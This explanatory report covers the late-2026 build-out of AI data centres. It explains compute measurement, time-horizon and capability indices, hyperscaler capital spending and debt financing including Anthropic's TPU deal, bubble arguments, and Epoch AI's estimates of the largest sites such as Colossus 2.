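# AI data-centre construction and what it implies for the pace of AI progress

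## What is AI computing power, and how is it measured?

AI data centres are groups of buildings full of specialised computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research institute Epoch AI expects the current wave of construction to rank among the largest infrastructure projects in history. Companies are building them to get more computing power, or compute. Developers have so far made better models largely by using more compute, so people who try to forecast AI follow the construction closely. Epoch AI tracks much of it from satellite images, building permits and company statements.

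### From the chip to the data centre

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. To produce a word, a computer multiplies its input by those parameters and adds up the results, many billions of times. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does this arithmetic fast by doing many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the industry's yardstick. It has 528 circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, and each performs 512 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock. Each step counts as two operations, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. The whole chip can therefore reach about 989 trillion operations a second, according to the calculation in the technical note *peak FLOPS*.

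A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The amount of computation in a task, such as a training run, is measured in FLOP, and computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 chip runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

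Developers link chips by the thousand because a single chip is too slow and has too little memory to train a large model. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train. A single H100 at full speed would have needed about 16,000 years. It would also have run out of memory, since it has 80 gigabytes and a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. So developers split the model and its training data across a cluster, a set of chips joined by fast connections. The connections matter as much as the chips because each chip regularly has to wait for the others' results.

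Short connections are faster, so engineers pack the chips tightly. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. A data centre also provides the network between racks, a connection to the electricity grid, backup diesel generators and sometimes on-site gas turbines.

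GPUs use only part of an AI data centre's power. For a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation, Epoch AI estimates that the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them, all the computing equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. Together, these ratios imply that the facility draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, so the GPUs use about 41% of the total.

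### The units and what they hide

IT power is the electrical power that a site's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. It is the most practical measure of a site's size because analysts can estimate it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that these figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Reported figures may refer to either IT power or total facility power, which includes the overheads. Under Epoch AI's default assumptions, a one-gigawatt facility has roughly 830 megawatts of IT power if it belongs to a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centres, such as Google or Amazon) and roughly 710 megawatts if it does not.

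Power also doesn't measure how much arithmetic the chips do per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that since mid-2024 the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months in IT power but every seven months in computing capacity. Capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

To add up chips of different makes and ages, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing the chips' combined peak speed by the peak speed of one H100. Epoch AI uses 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s for the H100. This is twice the figure above because it assumes a lower precision, with each number stored in 8 binary digits instead of 16, and an H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. A speed in FLOP/s therefore means little without its precision. Precision affects H100-equivalents less,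 since the factor of two tends to cancel. For example, based on the specifications in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, AMD's MI300X chip comes to 1.32 H100-equivalents at either precision. Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut for grids in which half the numbers are zero. Most uses cannot exploit it, so the listed speed has to be halved.

H100-equivalents don't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads from it about 40% faster. Faster reading helps when a model writes text, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters again for each new word and often spends longer fetching them than calculating.

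Chips achieve less than their peak speed because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and when hardware fails. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip (16-bit numbers) and a utilisation of 40%. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses

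100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 s ≈ 3×10^26 FLOP.

The total can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, a rule of thumb that Epoch AI cites. For example, training a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would take about 3×10^26 FLOP.

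The example is about the size of a frontier training run from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's cluster had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. At the speed assumed here, Grok 4's training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take 145 days on that cluster, or half that with 8-bit numbers. At 700 watts per chip, the GPUs alone would draw 70 megawatts. The GB200 ratios, which fit the older H100 only roughly, give about 120 megawatts of IT power and 170 megawatts for the whole facility. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the site would cost between $4 billion and $5 billion.

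### Experiments, training runs and inference

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, use their chips in three ways. They run experiments, mostly small, to find out which methods and data work. They then use a large part of a cluster for a final training run, which produces the model they release. After that, they run the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

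A final training run starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Making those attempts involves running the model, which is called inference, so the boundary between training and inference is less sharp than it was.

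Outsiders usually hear about the final training run, but it uses less compute than the rest of development. Ostrovsky reports Epoch AI estimates that put it below 25% of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A released model's FLOP total thus understates the compute behind it by a factor of four or more. Inference uses little compute per request but an enormous amount in total. A typical chatbot response takes about 10^14 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP equals about a trillion responses. AI agents, which work through long tasks on a user's behalf, use far more. The same chips can often handle research, final training runs and inference, and a company can shift them as its priorities change.

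### Two measures of capability

Compute is only an input. To say what it buys, forecasters need a measure of what models can do, and two have become standard.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do a set of software tasks as quickly as they can and averages the successful times to get each task's length. It then runs the model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success *p* to the length *t*:

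log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects the model's strength, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β). For GPT-4 it is about four minutes. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less than a human would take.

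The main weakness of time-horizon estimates is their imprecision for the most capable models, where forecasters most need precision, because long tasks are expensive to build and to time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until May 2026. For 29% of them, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with longer tasks. The best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, according to *AI Can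 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), but most of the human times behind that result are estimates.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

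A separate problem is that these are mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The November update included a task with no such answer, designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

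The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader than the time horizon but harder to picture. It is built from benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. Epoch AI says these tend to stop being informative within one to three years, once the best models get nearly everything right. The index can combine 41 benchmarks into one scale because some models have been tested on several of them. A statistical fit gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than one on an easy benchmark. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly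 to one doubling of the time horizon. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that conversion rate, the time horizon would double about every four months, which is close to what METR finds by measuring it directly.

The ECI's main weakness is that it relies on benchmark scores. Developers can tune a model to do well on known benchmarks, and its ECI score then overstates its general ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

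### From spending to dates

Money buys chips, more chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, and these produce more capable models. If each step holds, forecasters can use spending plans for data-centre construction to help estimate when models of a given capability will arrive.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) attributes progress mainly to scale. It finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as developers have used more chips, better hardware and longer training runs. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 is already visible in permits and cleared land.

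But spending on data centres is only a rough guide to computing power, the size of training runs, or AI progress. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, so compute can grow faster than budgets. Companies may use new chips to answer customers' requests instead of training models on more compute. Researchers also keep finding methods that achieve the same model performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress, so models could keep improving for some time even if construction stopped.

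## How much is being spent, and who pays?

Most totals for AI spending add up the capital expenditure of a few large companies. TrendForce, a market-research firm, tracks nine: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. On 14 October 2026 it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

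Forecasts of capital spending by nine cloud companies in 2026 rose sharply within a year. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for eight of them, excluding ByteDance. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the total for all nine at $830 billion in May. By August the forecast was $886.7 billion, nearly 90% of it from the five North American companies, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

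The companies also publish their own plans. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the guidance of the four largest spenders:

| Planned capital expenditure for 2026 | Guidance in January 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
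| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. To meet their guidance, they need to spend only about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks these four alone are likely to spend a trillion dollars.

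Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. Their consensus for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026).

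### Why the totals differ

The totals cover different companies and count different things. Company accounts include spending that has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending.

Company accounts can also omit AI spending. When a company rents a data centre, the developer that built it bears the construction cost. Meta will contribute 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, then pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve research note, warns that capital expenditure could increasingly understate investment in AI infrastructure as hyperscalers lease more of their capacity.

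Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, uses national statistics to estimate that AI-related construction, computing hardware and networking came to about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. This brought total computing infrastructure to about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. No official series separates AI from other computing, so Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributes anything above it to AI.

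Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, gives a higher figure for the same quarter, about 2% of GDP. He compares US GDP with the total capital expenditure of five companies, about $150 billion, although the companies spend some of that money abroad or on things other than data centres.

The spending adds less to economic growth than its size suggests, because American companies import much of the equipment and GDP excludes imports. Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of that quarter's 2.1% annualised growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

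Price is the most important complication for forecasts of AI progress. In October TrendForce raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. It gave three reasons, none of which means more computers: more expensive servers, component shortages that raise quoted prices, and suppliers that demand payment in advance. *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by almost 36% in 2027 and their value to grow by more than 90%, to nearly $920 billion. The average AI server would therefore cost about 40% more. Some of that increase buys more computing power, because customers are moving to larger and newer systems, but some of it is inflation.

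Memory chips account for much of the inflation. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by about 270% in 2026, and that memory would make up 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure that year and 68% in 2027. The 68% looks too high, because 68% of $1.5 trillion would be about $1 trillion, and TrendForce's own October figures imply that all the servers sold in the world that year will be worth only about $1.1 trillion. Even so, a doubling of spending in 2026 clearly doesn't mean twice as many chips.

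### What one gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) estimated a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for land, buildings, labour, and mechanical and electrical equipment.

Epoch AI also gives a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. (That this equals the hardware cost is a coincidence.) The two estimates describe the same data centre. One gigawatt of servers means about 1.14 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI at the time put facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, so the facility draws about 1.5 gigawatts:

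$44 billion ÷ (1.14 × 1.3) ≈ $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

Dividing the cost by the IT power alone gives about $39 billion per gigawatt, close to the $38 billion in Epoch AI's newer model from May 2026. A "one-gigawatt" data centre can therefore cost between $30 billion and $44 billion, depending on where the company measures the gigawatt. Either estimate may be too low for a buyer in late 2026 because memory prices have risen.

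Mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of the cost of data-centre capacity, according to the investment bank Bernstein's breakdown in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers for 5%, and backup power supplies and cooling for about 4% each.

To get an annual cost that can be compared with a data centre's revenue, Epoch AI spreads the purchase price of each asset over its life and adds a return for investors. Each dollar spent on servers and networking then costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the facility costs 13 cents. The total for a gigawatt of IT power is $8.5 billion a year, of which $0.9 billion is operating costs. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. The total depends heavily on how long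 the computing equipment lasts. It is $13 billion a year if the equipment needs replacing after three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### From cash flow to debt

Hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres with cash from their businesses, but for most of them that is no longer enough. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year, and operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before investment) by about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

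Results for that quarter suggest that it did, or came very close. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Epoch AI's trends had pointed to this happening in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. A European Commission fine and a large inventory bill worsened Alphabet's figure. The combined free cash flow of these three companies and Microsoft over the previous twelve months was still positive, at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

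Microsoft is in a better position than rivals that have to raise more of their money from investors, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between them.

Negative free cash flow does not mean that a company is making a loss. A company pays for a server when it buys it, but its accounts spread the cost over the server's useful life, which Alphabet puts at six years. All five hyperscalers in Epoch AI's analysis were profitable, and their profits were growing. They have to find the cash now, though, and they are raising it in several ways:

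- They sell bonds. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).
- They sell shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion this way, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports.
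- They rent. The investment manager PIMCO counts $822 billion of future lease payments that hyperscalers have signed up to but that do not yet appear on their balance sheets. The figure was $675 billion at the end of February 2026.

Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capital expenditure for 2026. It also had $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations.

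The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. It is more concerned about the links between borrowers than about any single borrower. The same banks, bond funds and private lenders now finance chip companies, data-centre developers and hyperscalers, often through companies set up for a single deal, so trouble in one place could spread to the others. The Bank also thinks the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

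### How Anthropic borrowed against its future payments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no large older business to pay for its data centres. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies almost $50 billion of debt funding those plans, with about $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for buildings.

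The chips are Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), with a combined power draw of more than one gigawatt. The deal works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the TPU racks for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, borrows the money from investors. Funds that the investment firm Apollo manages lead the group, which also includes Blackstone and global banks.
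3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.

Such a company, called a special-purpose vehicle, keeps the lease, the racks and the debt separate from everyone's other business, so lenders know exactly which payments and equipment back their loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

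The debt has three parts, or tranches, which carry different risks:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The chip company Broadcom, which profits when customers deploy more TPUs, protects some of the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale raises too little to repay the A1 and A2 investors, Broadcom makes up the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B investors don't have this protection and depend on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks.

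The backstop is worth at most 2.75 percentage points, the gap between A2 and B, because A2 investors also get their money back first. On $24 billion, that is up to $660 million a year in interest.

Fluidstack is renting five sites to house racks for Anthropic. At each site, a separate project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

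| Site | Developer | IT power | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion |

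Google has the same role here as Broadcom has for the chips. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease begins, so until then lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the work. They charge 7.75% interest, which suggests that they still see real risks.

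These amounts fit the estimates of cost per gigawatt. The chip debt is somewhat above the $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the hardware in one gigawatt of servers. The building debt is $10.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is most of the roughly $12 billion that Epoch AI's estimate implies for everything except hardware.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Investors committed the money against future payments from Anthropic, a young company, and Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend the chip deal to be the first of many, with more than 20 gigawatts planned for several developers by 2028. But the deal is weaker evidence of lenders' faith in Anthropic itself than its size suggests, because only $4.5 billion, about 9% of the total, has no guarantee from Broadcom or Google. The deal mainly shows that AI developers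 can borrow a great deal if larger companies are willing to guarantee the debt.

### Is it a bubble?

People who call the boom a bubble point to arrangements like these. In circular financing, a supplier lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts, and the customers use the money to buy its products. The supplier's sales then depend partly on its own credit. A guarantee also shifts the risk of default to the supplier. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could owe billions of dollars just as demand for TPUs fell.

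The other main argument is that revenue lags far behind spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft increased their revenue by an average of 16.5% in 2025 and their capital expenditure by 60%, according to Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026). In spring 2026, *AI Capex Arms Race* put direct AI revenue at roughly 15% of AI capital expenditure. It cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure, against the $50–100 billion it was earning.

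The 15% figure makes the gap look worse than it is, because it compares one year's revenue with the price of equipment that will earn money for several years. It is better to compare revenue with annual cost, which Epoch AI's model puts at $8.5 billion for a site that costs $38 billion to build, or 22% of the upfront price. At that rate, the $957 billion of spending that TrendForce expects for 2026 would have to bring in about $210 billion a year to cover its costs, or about $330 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. These estimates are rough. They are too high in that they treat all the spending as AI spending, but too low in that they leave out data centres from earlier years and AI companies' salaries and other costs.

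Revenue is well below that level but is growing very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. By spring, their combined annualised revenue was about a third of the $210 billion, not counting other companies' AI revenue.

There is also evidence that demand exceeds supply. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) and *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) both found strong demand for AI in the October results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes the company's cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

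However, AI developers are among the biggest cloud customers, so cloud revenue is not independent evidence. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If developers could no longer raise money, cloud companies would lose some of their growth.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The revenue figures show that customers want AI at today's prices, which rules out the simplest version of the bubble argument, that nobody is paying for AI. They don't show that customers will spend enough to cover the $1.5 trillion of equipment that TrendForce expects companies to buy in 2027. The cash-flow figures show that the companies increasingly need investors to believe that customers will. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports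 that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, sees a risk even if the profits only arrive late. A heavily indebted company may not be able to wait that long.

Investors can change their minds quickly. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered.

### If the lending stopped

A halt to new lending would hit AI developers and specialist data-centre companies first, since they depend on it most. The largest hyperscalers could carry on for longer, because operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still exceeded their capital expenditure by $62 billion over the year to September 2026. Without new debt, they could probably keep spending at around that year's average rate, less whatever they need for dividends and debt repayments, but they could not spend a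 trillion dollars in 2027. Those with large purchase commitments would also have to keep paying suppliers or renegotiate.

Sites that are already funded would mostly go ahead. Lenders have committed the funds for Anthropic's TPUs, and the five project companies have raised their construction debt. But a building under construction may not yet have funding for its computers. Hardware is about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, and the buyer can finance it separately, as the racks arrive. Some sites now visible in satellite images could therefore open late or partly empty.

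## How big are the largest AI data centres?

The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its owner is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 1,246 megawatts of IT power and chips equal to about 1.5 million H100s. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

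Companies often announce the final size of a site without saying how much of it is running, so most figures for operating capacity are outsiders' estimates.

### How outsiders measure a site

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish one from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling units with fans, around the building or on its roof; a row of backup generators; and a nearby electrical substation. Analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases, but they find some by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

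Free low-resolution images are enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. To count fans, the analysts buy sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They then estimate the computing capacity in three steps:

1. **From cooling to power.** Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. IT power is the capacity per unit times the number of units, divided by an allowance for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.
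2. **From power to chips.** The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If the type of chip is unknown, the analysts infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.
3. **From chips to H100-equivalents.** They convert the total using the chips' peak speeds.

If a company has disclosed the type and number of its chips, analysts can get a more reliable estimate without the cooling model. For example, SpaceX's stock-market filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes the 210 megawatts to be server power. Adding 14% for the other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Each processor is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster has 278,000 H100-equivalents.

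Permits can be used to check the cooling model. For a Google building in Omaha, the model put the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Permits also list backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches a site's peak demand, although this is less true of the largest sites.

The model can produce large errors if analysts misidentify cooling equipment. It estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work for standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

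An estimate of 1,037 megawatts has the usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so the true figure is probably between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. The exact order of the top few sites is therefore uncertain, and trackers disagree about it. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI listed Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

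In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. At the end of November, the database had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Including cooling and other overheads, they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand, though data centres use only 60–80% of their capacity on average. The analysts look for the largest sites first and know the United States best, so their list of the largest sites is probably more complete than their total, but they could have missed a very large site outside the United States.

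### The leading sites

The five largest operating sites by IT power are all in the United States. These are Epoch AI's estimates from the end of November 2026, with the ratio of compute to power added:

| Site | Chip owner | Operating IT power | Operating compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
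| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, had more power than any other site for most of November. Colossus 2 passed it only in the last days of the month, when Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. But New Carlisle was already well behind in computing capacity, because Amazon equips it with its own Trainium2 chips. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud division said that about 500,000 of them were running there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) counts these as equivalent to 300,000 H100s, or 0.6 H100s per chip. Each Nvidia chip at Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The Nvidia chips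 also draw more power, but Colossus 2 still has 50% more computing capacity per megawatt.

The order is different by planned capacity. Fairwater Wisconsin leads with 2,263 megawatts of IT power, followed by New Carlisle with 1,925, a Stargate site in New Mexico with 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana with 1,632. Epoch AI expects all four to reach these levels in 2028. Colossus 2 is fifth, with 1,531 megawatts expected in 2027.

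These data centres vary greatly in how much has been built. More than half of New Carlisle's planned power is already operating, and builders had laid foundations for some of the remaining buildings by May 2026. The first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin, about 450,000 H100-equivalents, was running by April, according to data Epoch AI published in June. Meta began clearing land for Hyperion in December 2024, but nothing was running there yet, and Epoch AI expects the first computers to start running in January 2028.

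### How fast the record is rising

In September 2024, the largest AI data centre was Colossus 1, also in Memphis, with 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as much computing capacity. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the ten records up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The latest estimate for Colossus 2 is almost exactly on that trend.

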